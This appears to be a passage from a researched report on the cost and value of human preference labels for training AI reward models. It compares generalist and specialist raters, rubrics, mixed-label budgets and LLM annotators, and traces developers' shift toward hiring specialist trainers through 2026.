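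| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

For mathematics and science jobs open to US residents, the median across all platforms was $90.

Some of the variation comes from hiring in different countries, but large gaps remain among jobs open to US residents. For those jobs in law, medicine and finance, Surge AI's median was $300 and Volga Partners' was $24. Seniority probably explains part of the rest, since a nurse and a heart surgeon both count as medical experts.

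The best-paid listings offer even more. In October 2026, they offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, specialists in condensed matter physics up to $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour*. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) attributes these figures to Bloomberg. The reported average at Mercor, a large supplier of specialist raters, was $110 an hour.

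Job boards show the pay companies advertise, but they don't show what raters earn because, as EconoTimes points out, listings don't show how consistently contractors can get paid hours. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature about this work on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a writer called Katya who joined a Mercor project where each task took several hours. Managers paused the project two days after she started and later canceled it.

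Developers also pay more than raters receive. Mercor pays its contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which cites The Information's account of a financial document. A developer therefore pays Mercor about $1.50 for every dollar a contractor earns, or $165 an hour at the average contractor rate of $110. Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 56% by 2030. If contractors' pay were its only direct cost, a 56% margin would mean charging about $2.27 per dollar of pay. But Mercor expects part of the increase to come from selling other services, so the markup on labels may not rise that much.

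### From an hour to a label

The cost of a label follows from these figures:

cost per label = hourly pay × (minutes per item / 60) × supplier's markup

The next table combines advertised pay with the time raters needed in three studies: Yang and colleagues on legal drafts, Liu and colleagues on code, and Pandit and colleagues on mathematics. The last column uses Mercor's markup of 1.5. The studies didn't pay these prices.

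| Task | Minutes per item | Pay per hour | Pay per item | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer compares two legal drafts | 1.9 | $20–$141 | $0.63–$4.47 | $0.95–$6.70 |
| A programmer compares two short programs | 7.8 | $30–$110 | $3.90–$14.30 | $5.85–$21.45 |
| A mathematician grades an answer step by step and another reviews the grading | 153 | $90 | $230 | $344 |

A label from a lawyer paid $141 an hour can cost less than one from a programmer paid $110, because the lawyer's comparison takes a quarter of the time.

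Rankings can lower the price of each label. GDPval's graders took 109 minutes on average for a first review, which would cost a developer about $300 at Mercor's average pay. If a grader ranked four pieces of work in that time, the ranking would give six pairwise labels at about $50 each. But all six would depend on one person's reading of the task, so a single misunderstanding could spoil several of them.

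Quality control raises the price of labels. NVIDIA's team discarded about half of the original judgments for HelpSteer2, which roughly doubled the cost of each one it kept. Developers also have to pay for screening raters, training them and writing instructions, and on a small project this could cost more than the labels themselves.

### Nine generalists or one specialist

An example with invented prices shows when expert labels are worth the extra money. A generalist, meaning a non-expert rater who has passed a basic screening, charges $20 an hour and takes 10 minutes per label, so each label costs $3.33, and the generalist is right 70% of the time. A specialist charges $120 an hour and takes 15 minutes, so each label costs $30, and the specialist is right 90% of the time. These prices include the supplier's margin.

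For $30, a developer can buy either the specialist's label or nine generalist votes. The table also includes smaller groups of generalists and uses the same two cases as the earlier calculations of voting accuracy. In the first case, errors are independent. In the mixed case, generalists are right 30% of the time on the fifth of the items that are misleading and 80% of the time on the rest.

| Labels per item | Cost | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy if a fifth of items mislead |
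|---|---|---|---|
| 1 generalist | $3.33 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 generalists | $10.00 | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| 5 generalists | $16.67 | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| 9 generalists | $30.00 | 90.1% | 80.4% |
| 1 specialist | $30.00 | 90% | 90% |

Nine generalists and one specialist are equally good value when errors are independent, but when some items are misleading, the specialist makes about half as many mistakes for the same money. This example favors the specialist because it assumes that misleading items don't mislead specialists at all.

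A developer with many unlabeled pairs also has to choose between labeling more pairs and labeling them more accurately. $30,000 buys 1,000 specialist labels, about 100 of them wrong, or one generalist label on each of 9,000 pairs, about 2,700 of them wrong. The larger set may still train a better reward model if its errors are scattered, because the 6,300 correct labels outweigh 2,700 wrong ones that share no pattern.

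### Information per dollar

Information theory offers a way to compare labels of different quality and price. The uncertainty left after a label that is right with probability p is its binary entropy, measured in bits:

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If a rater is right half the time, H(p) is 1, and the label removes none of the uncertainty about which answer is better. If the rater is always right, H(p) is 0 and the label removes all of it. A label that costs c dollars therefore provides this much information per dollar:

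(1 − H(p)) / c

The generalist's label provides 0.119 bits for $3.33, or about 0.036 bits per dollar. The specialist's provides 0.531 bits for $30, or about 0.018 bits per dollar, half as much. The specialist would roughly match the generalist by charging $60 an hour instead of $120, or by taking seven and a half minutes per label instead of 15. But if the generalist's accuracy fell from 70% to 60%, the generalist would provide only about 0.009 bits per dollar, half of what the specialist provides at $30 a label.

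The measure works best when each label is for a different pair, because the bits from several labels on the same pair don't simply add up. Adding the bits from nine generalist labels would give 1.07, but choosing between two answers involves at most one bit of uncertainty. If the generalists' errors are independent, their majority verdict provides about 0.53 bits, the same as the specialist's label. If a fifth of the items mislead them, it provides only 0.29 bits, because later votes mostly repeat the earlier ones.

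Shared errors also distort the measure because it gives a rater who is right 30% of the time the same score as one who is right 70% of the time. The scores are equal because anyone who knew that a rater was usually wrong could reverse the labels. But a developer doesn't know which items mislead generalists and so can't reverse those labels, and training on them teaches the reward model to prefer the wrong answers.

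### Mixing cheap and expensive labels

A developer can also buy both kinds of label. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested how best to divide a fixed budget between expensive and cheap labels when training a language model to classify text into two categories. The expensive labels were the correct answers from existing datasets, and the cheap ones came from a much smaller language model. The assumed prices were $1 and $0.10 per label. They trained the larger model on the cheap labels first and then on the expensive ones.

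The table shows the best accuracy this method reached on three tasks about common sense and everyday situations. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Cheap labels, as a share of all labels | Cheap labels, as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
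| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

With very little money, it was best to buy only cheap labels, because the budget would have bought too few expensive ones to train on. With a medium budget, the model first learned roughly what to do from many cheap labels, until spending more on them added little. Training on a smaller number of expensive labels then corrected it. With enough money for about a thousand expensive labels, cheap ones were hardly worth buying.

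If an expensive label costs $30 instead of $1, the middle budget rises from $257 to about $7,700. This conversion is rough, because the point at which cheap labels stop helping depends on the task and the model. Mallen and Belrose found weak evidence that larger models need fewer labels. GPT-4o mini, now an old model, reached 92% accuracy on exam questions after training on about ten correct labels. If this holds for newer models, a developer may be able to afford all the specialist labels a task requires.

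At the middle budget, buying expensive labels for the items on which the partly trained model was least certain raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. This gain is within the range of variation between training runs, and choosing items this way makes the raters wait until the first stage of training ends.

The biggest reason for caution is that the cheap labels came from a small model rather than from people, and its mistakes may follow a different pattern from those of crowdworkers who prefer fluent answers. The tasks were also easy for an ordinary reader, and Mallen and Belrose acknowledge it is unclear how closely their setup resembles work that challenges human experts.

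### Labeling easier questions instead

Non-experts may not need to judge hard answers at all if a model can learn from their labels on easy ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained language models on easy questions, such as high school science, and tested them on hard ones, such as college science. They compared the results with training on hard questions and with no training:

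share of the gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

If a model scored 50% on hard questions without training, 70% after training on hard questions and 66% after training on easy ones, easy training would have produced 80% of the gain from hard training. In most of the experiments, this share was between 70% and 100%. Hase and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned much of the relevant science before this training, and that the easy questions were enough to get them to use it.

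When hard questions cost twice as much to label as easy ones, spending the same amount on easy questions more often than not gave higher accuracy on the hard test. In another test, where hard questions had twice the label error rate of easy ones, training on easy questions gave better results once at least 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

Suppose the generalist is right 95% of the time on easy pairs. At the invented prices above, the generalist's labels then provide about 0.21 bits per dollar, 12 times as much as the specialist's labels on hard pairs. But this information is about easy pairs, so its value depends on how much of it carries over to hard ones.

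That share can shrink when the gap in difficulty grows. In one test on college science questions, it was 74% when the training questions came from eighth grade and 57% when they came from third grade. The models were small by current standards and may have seen some of the test questions before. Hase and colleagues could only use questions with known answers, so they couldn't test material that nobody can label reliably.

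They trained models to answer questions rather than to compare answers, so their results may not apply fully to preference labels. Results from NVIDIA's reward models suggest that preferences can carry over between subjects, since labels on science and mathematics produced a better judge of code than labels on code did. But a reward model trained on easy pairs might learn that good answers are clear and polite, which would not help it find a wrong dose in a clear, polite answer.

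### Sending only some items to people

Some items need a person's judgment more than others, and a developer can save money by finding them. Microsoft researchers tried this with everyday preferences. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on its labels. They then checked how strongly the reward model's scores supported each label:

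- If the scores strongly supported GPT-4o's label, they kept it.
- If the scores strongly contradicted the label, they reversed it automatically.
- People judged pairs on which the scores contradicted the label less strongly.

They trained a new reward model on the corrected labels and repeated the process several times. The training data included each human label several times, which gave human labels more weight than GPT-4o's.

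On the first dataset, conversations with an assistant, human labels on 6% of the pairs raised the reward model's agreement with human preferences from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On the second, summaries of Reddit posts, human labels on 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Each human label on a carefully chosen pair improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair for the conversations, and about five times as much for the summaries.

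Xu and colleagues also trained language models on the resulting labels. Against a model with no preference training, the model trained on these labels for assistant conversations won 58.1% of the time, and one trained entirely on human labels won 55.7%. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the removal of noisy labels. Another language model judged the comparisons, so the results are weaker evidence than people's votes would be.

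If specialist labels worked the same way, a developer could buy 60 of them for every 1,000 pairs and pay $1,800 plus the cost of running the models, instead of $30,000. But the method needs a model that already gets most of the easy cases right and whose mistakes stand out. If GPT-4o had consistently preferred a plausible but wrong treatment, the reward model would have learned the same preference and scored that treatment higher. The results also don't show that the method finds factual errors, because the reference answers were ordinary raters' preferences.

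Routing by disagreement between people has a similar weakness. Suppose three generalists at $3.33 each label every item, and the $30 specialist decides whenever they disagree. If a fifth of the items mislead the generalists, this costs an average of $25.30 per item and is right 87.4% of the time. Sending everything to the specialist would cost less than $5 more per item and be more accurate. All three generalists agree on the wrong answer for 34% of the misleading items, so the specialist never sees them.

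A developer who could recognize the misleading items in advance would do much better. Sending those items to the specialist and the rest to three generalists would cost $14 per item, less than half the price of sending everything to the specialist. The labels would be right 89.7% of the time, almost as often as the specialist's alone. The subject of the prompt may be a useful guide, because a developer can send all questions about drug doses to a pharmacist without knowing how generalists would vote on them.

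### Language models in place of experts

Most of these costs would disappear if a language model could match a specialist, but early tests were discouraging. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, gave models the instructions that experts had followed when labeling six datasets in finance, law and biomedicine. GPT-4o matched the expert labels 67.8% of the time on average. It did best at finding particular clauses in contracts (82.2%) and worst at sorting passages from court decisions by function into seven categories (44.4%).

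Spending more on each label helped little. Having GPT-4o answer five times and taking the most common answer roughly tripled the cost but raised average accuracy only to 69.6%. In a follow-up with newer models, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mostly did not do statistically significantly better than the others. Letting three models discuss their labels improved accuracy, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, even when another model had given the correct one.

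Tseng and colleagues overstate the gap when they describe the models, all of which are now old, as 32% to 43% behind human experts. They counted the experts' labels as 100% correct, but a second expert would also have disagreed with some of those labels. Most of the tasks also had more than two options, so the percentages can't be compared with accuracy on preference labels, where guessing gives 50%.

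Comparing models with a second expert is fairer. Newer models did about as well as the second expert on simple verdicts about proofs and on rubrics in law and finance, but not on detailed grades for Olympiad proofs or on GDPval's professional work.

A developer who uses a model as a rater still needs specialists to check its work. The cost of checking depends mostly on how precisely the developer needs to estimate the model's accuracy, and very little on how many labels the model produces. If a model agrees with specialists about 90% of the time, checking 400 items gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. At $30 per item, this costs $12,000, compared with $300,000 for specialist labels on 10,000 pairs. But if the specialists themselves are right only 90% of the time, even a perfect model would disagree with them on a tenth of the items, so some of the checks need a stronger reference,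 such as several specialists who discuss their disagreements.

### When each arrangement is cheaper

Collecting one generalist label per pair is the cheapest choice if the developer has plenty of pairs and an attentive reader can judge most of them. On hard tasks, these labels are worth buying only if the raters' errors are random rather than systematic.

Several generalist votes are worth buying when pairs are scarce and the raters' errors are nearly independent. Under those conditions, at the invented prices, 15 generalists would reach 95% accuracy for $50, while three specialists would reach 97% for $90 and one specialist could not reach 95%. A developer can test for shared errors by spending $3,000 on nine generalist votes for each of 100 items with reliable reference answers. If individuals are right 70% of the time and the majority of nine is right only about 80% of the time, more votes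 will not help much.

A specialist is cheaper than a group of generalists if the required accuracy is higher than generalists can reach by adding more votes, or if the specialist can judge an item quickly. Replacing one generalist label with a specialist's costs $26.67 more and prevents one error in every five items, or $133 per error prevented. Using nine generalists instead of the specialist also costs $133 per error prevented if their errors are independent, but $256 if a fifth of the items are misleading. Neither option is worthwhile if a wrong label costs the developer only $50, as might be true of a question about a holiday itinerary.

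Mixing cheap and specialist labels makes the most sense when a developer can afford a few hundred specialist labels but not a few thousand, and when the cheap labels are right often enough to improve the model. If the developer can tell which subjects mislead generalists, sending those subjects to specialists is better than dividing the money evenly.

A language model is cheaper than any of these if it agrees with specialists about as often as they agree with each other and the dataset is large enough to justify the cost of checking the model. For a few hundred labels, checking it properly would cost about as much as having specialists label everything.

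## How developers moved from crowdworkers to specialists

In 2022, developers had little reason to pay specialist rates for labels, because they mostly asked raters for judgments that any careful reader could make.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose raters in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI. They screened for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting potentially harmful answers, not for knowledge of a subject. The prompts mostly suited such raters. About 46% of those used for the reward model were requests for a piece of text, such as a short story, another 11% were requests for ideas, and only 15% were questions.

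According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), about 90% of the contractors had an undergraduate or master's degree. They were non-experts only because OpenAI did not match their degrees to the prompts. Screening did not make them more consistent. Screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group hired without screening.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes Anthropic's more informal way of choosing raters. The company invited experienced American workers from Mechanical Turk to chat with its models and pick the better of two replies at each turn. Roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the early data. Anthropic kept working with those who wrote the most sophisticated and varied messages, guessing that good writers would also be good judges.

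When the researchers later compared the crowdworkers' choices with their own, the two matched only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. The researchers had told crowdworkers to reward honest answers but did not expect them to check many facts. Crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking them.

Anthropic chose familiar tasks because it believed human feedback is most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to express but hard to turn into a formula. It also hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one. That was a reasonable expectation for everyday conversation but a poor one for questions about drug doses.

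### From undergraduates to accountants

OpenAI may have reached the limits of this approach early. The founder of Invisible Tech, which supplies trainers, told Reuters that OpenAI approached the company in spring 2022 because an early version of ChatGPT made things up (*If your AI seems smarter, it's thanks to smarter human trainers*, 2024). OpenAI did not comment, so this is only the supplier's account. By January 2023, OpenAI had taken on roughly 1,000 remote contractors in six months, according to Albergotti and Matsakis in *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete*. OpenAI's own papers contain little about what came next, and *Decoding Alignment* found no further information about the people who labeled data for GPT-4 or later work.

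Ivan Zhang, co-founder of Cohere, which develops models for businesses, told Reuters in September 2024 that a year earlier the company could "get away with hiring undergraduates" to improve its models in general. By the time of the interview, it was using licensed physicians, financial analysts and accountants. NVIDIA also moved from generalists for HelpSteer2 in 2024 to a partly specialist group for HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025.

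Some suppliers moved to specialists along with their customers. Scale AI helped OpenAI find contractors for InstructGPT in 2022, and three years later published PRBench, which relied on legal and financial professionals. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment platform that matched technology companies with engineers abroad. It changed its business after many AI developers asked it to find professionals who could produce training data, according to a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine that 凤凰网 published in Chinese. Surge AI, whose workers had written and rated chatbot answers, now advertises lawyers who have argued before the Supreme Court, though its advertising doesn't show who does most of the work.

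### xAI replaces its generalists

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shifted abruptly toward specialists. In September 2025, it dismissed at least 500 people from the team that labeled data for its Grok chatbot, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*, which cites Business Insider. The company told them it was cutting back on general tutors. When Reuters asked for comment, xAI pointed to a post saying it would expand its specialist tutor team tenfold, with openings in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

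At the start of 2026, xAI was recruiting accountants, finance experts, scientists and comedians. By June it had paused this hiring, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Stocktwits' *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* says the company's human resources department could not keep up with applicants. The training team still had hundreds of experts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

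The dismissals show that xAI expected more from specialists than from generalists, but these reports don't compare Grok's performance before and after the change. Nor does the pause show that the specialists fell short of xAI's expectations.

### The workforce in late 2026

Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each, or 73 minutes of work at the company's reported average of $110 an hour, so many of these professionals must be working part-time or waiting for tasks. Mercor also says its network has more than five million experts, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. The 30,000 contractors would be less than 1% of that network.

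The daily total is consistent with Mercor's known finances. Its June 2026 revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year, according to 茄子, which cites The Information. If two-thirds of that went to contractors, they would receive about $3.7 million a day. Revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*).

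Total spending is harder to establish. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites a 2025 TIME estimate that each leading developer spends about $1 billion a year on data from people, including generalists. In China, the boom began about half a year later, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating a valuation of $2.5 billion in September 2026.

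Suppliers now recruit far beyond medicine, law and software. The feature in 凤凰网 lists chefs, archivists, private investigators, police sergeants and wildlife conservation scientists. One advertisement was for an expert in the humor of North American teenagers.

Nearly all of the more than 30 workers interviewed for the feature described projects that demanded more of them as the time allowed and the pay decreased. Software recorded one writer's working time to the second. He switched it off while reading instructions and kept working unpaid when a task exceeded its time limit, so that he would appear faster. Business Insider reported that in November 2025 Mercor told thousands of contractors that a project for Meta was ending, then offered them similar work that they said paid less. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that even the most qualified workers are easily replaced.

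Such conditions can also make the data worse. One retail expert had to write requests that a model would fail. After managers cut the time for each task from eight hours to three and a half, she turned off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to make the requests harder. Suppliers forbid such use of chatbots because they sell human expertise, and the developer ends up paying a specialist's price for work that a model partly did. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how common this is.

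### Why lay comparisons stopped being enough

As models improved, the remaining differences between their answers became harder to judge. There was already a sign of this in Anthropic's 2022 paper, where reward models were worse at predicting which answer a crowdworker would choose when both had high scores. The researchers suggested that telling sophisticated answers apart may require greater ability, though the reward models had also seen few very good answers during training.

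Easy comparisons also teach a reward model less and less. In the Bradley–Terry formula, if the reward model gives probability p to the answer the rater chose, the label pushes the gap between the two scores in proportion to

1 − p

When the reward model gives each answer a 50% chance of winning, a label's push on the model is 0.5. When it gives the rater's choice a 98% chance, the push is 0.02, or 25 times smaller. Adding many more labels on obviously bad answers would therefore change the model little. Labels on close pairs would change it more, but on hard tasks non-experts are most likely to get those labels wrong.

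According to the feature in 凤凰网, the industry had begun to worry that chatbots trained on human ratings sounded clever but were too unreliable for real work. In programming and mathematics, automatic checks let models learn by trial and error without human raters. Financial analyses and advertisements had no objective test, so developers began paying professionals to write criteria that could serve as one.

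A weak job market made these professionals easier to hire, which helps explain how suppliers could find so many, though not why developers wanted them. Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, found that in August 2025 it had over 16% fewer job postings than a year earlier, while each posting received 26% more applications.

### From choosing an answer to writing a rubric

A specialist can write a rubric, like those in PRBench, without seeing the model's answers. A model grader then checks each new answer against the rubric's criteria, and the total score becomes the reward in training.

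Suppose the prompt is, "My mother takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and has a headache. Can she take ibuprofen?" A pharmacist might write the rubric below. The last column shows the scores for this answer: "No, taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. Paracetamol is usually a safer choice. If the headache doesn't go away, she should see her doctor."

| Criterion | Points | Awarded |
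|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen because of the risk of bleeding | 8 | 8 |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | 5 | 5 |
| Mentions that regular use of paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect | 3 | 0 |
| Says that a sudden, severe headache or one after a fall needs emergency care | 8 | 0 |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | 0 |

The answer earns 13 of 24 points, or 54%. A lay rater might have been satisfied with it because nothing in it is false. The rubric shows that it omits the most urgent warning, since a headache can be a sign of bleeding in the brain.

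If the pharmacist charges $120 an hour and takes two hours, the rubric costs $240. During training, the model might write 16 answers to this prompt in each of 20 rounds. Having the pharmacist spend five minutes reading each of those 320 answers would cost $3,200. A reward model is a fairer comparison, since it can also score any number of answers once it has learned from preference labels. But it has to infer what matters in this case from labels on other questions, while the pharmacist writes that directly into the rubric. However, the developer needs a new rubric for each prompt.

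The rubric can also miss errors that a preference label would probably reflect. Suppose another answer is identical except that it tells the mother to stop taking warfarin until the headache has gone. Stopping it could cause a dangerous blood clot, but the pharmacist did not foresee this advice and wrote no criterion against it, so this answer also gets 54%. The pharmacist would probably have noticed the problem when comparing the two answers.

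The grader can also misread a criterion. If it counts "she should see her doctor" as the emergency warning, the score rises from 54% to 88%. Random misreadings would partly cancel out over many answers, but a consistent one would teach the model that this vague sentence is enough, and the model might never give the emergency warning.

Evidence on how well rubrics work is mixed. A model applied PRBench's criteria about as consistently as a second professional did, but JudgmentBench's lawyers did worse with rubrics than with direct comparisons, partly because drafts often received the same score. Rubrics may therefore work better for catching known faults than for choosing between two good answers.

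DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) shows that training on criteria can produce a strong model. Its developers used scores from a proof-checking model, which had learned from experts, to train a model to write proofs. They did not train a version on scores from non-experts, so the result doesn't show how much the experts' knowledge contributed.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts only compared pairs of reports instead of writing criteria themselves, and a model learned from their choices to write a rubric for each request. This could save experts hours of work, but the rubrics would also reward whatever led them to prefer a report, including its length.

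Besides rubrics, developers pay specialists to write ideal answers, explain the reasoning behind them step by step and invent tasks that current models fail. Mercor also has teams act out a workplace. In one project, workers produced emails, meeting notes and financial forecasts for an imaginary mining company considering a move into data centers, and another team used the documents to write difficult tasks. 虎嗅网 also describes demand shifting from labels to tasks, simulated environments and ways of checking the results.

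### Whether specialists made the models better

The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same pairs of answers, one with labels from laypeople and one with labels from specialists, and compare the copies using reference answers from neither group. Public evidence of this kind is scarce. MultiPref has both kinds of label on the same pairs, but no reference answers.

NVIDIA's results on code don't isolate the effect of expertise, because its newer dataset differed from the older one in more than who labeled it. But they suggest that a model trained on specialists' labels can judge correctness poorly if the specialists' instructions or tastes favor other qualities, as seems to have happened with the software engineers.

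Changes in a developer's models over time are even weaker evidence. Cohere's models may well have improved after physicians and accountants replaced undergraduates, but developers also change their training methods, data and computing power between models.

Developers' spending on specialist data is some evidence that the data is worth buying, because developers can run experiments that outsiders can't see. According to 虎嗅网, they have begun to calculate the return on purchased data and to run ablations, in which they train a model with and without part of the data and compare the results. Some developers stopped buying from suppliers whose data they found disorganized. These checks make continued purchases better evidence than early ones, which a developer may have made mainly because its competitors were buying.

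A supplier's valuation is weaker evidence, since it reflects what investors expect to earn. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) argues that demand for specialized knowledge grows as models become more capable, but Foody runs Mercor and has an interest in that prediction. Mercor is also preparing for other possibilities. It expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, and in July 2026 it announced the purchase of Deeptune, which designs simulated software environments, according to 茄子. Some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback for certain tasks.

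Even a successful private ablation might not show that expertise was the cause. Developers usually give specialists more time, higher pay and more detailed instructions than crowdworkers, and a careful generalist working under the same conditions might achieve part of the improvement. Some of the data may not come from specialists, since 虎嗅网 also mentions reports of experts putting their names on model-generated material.
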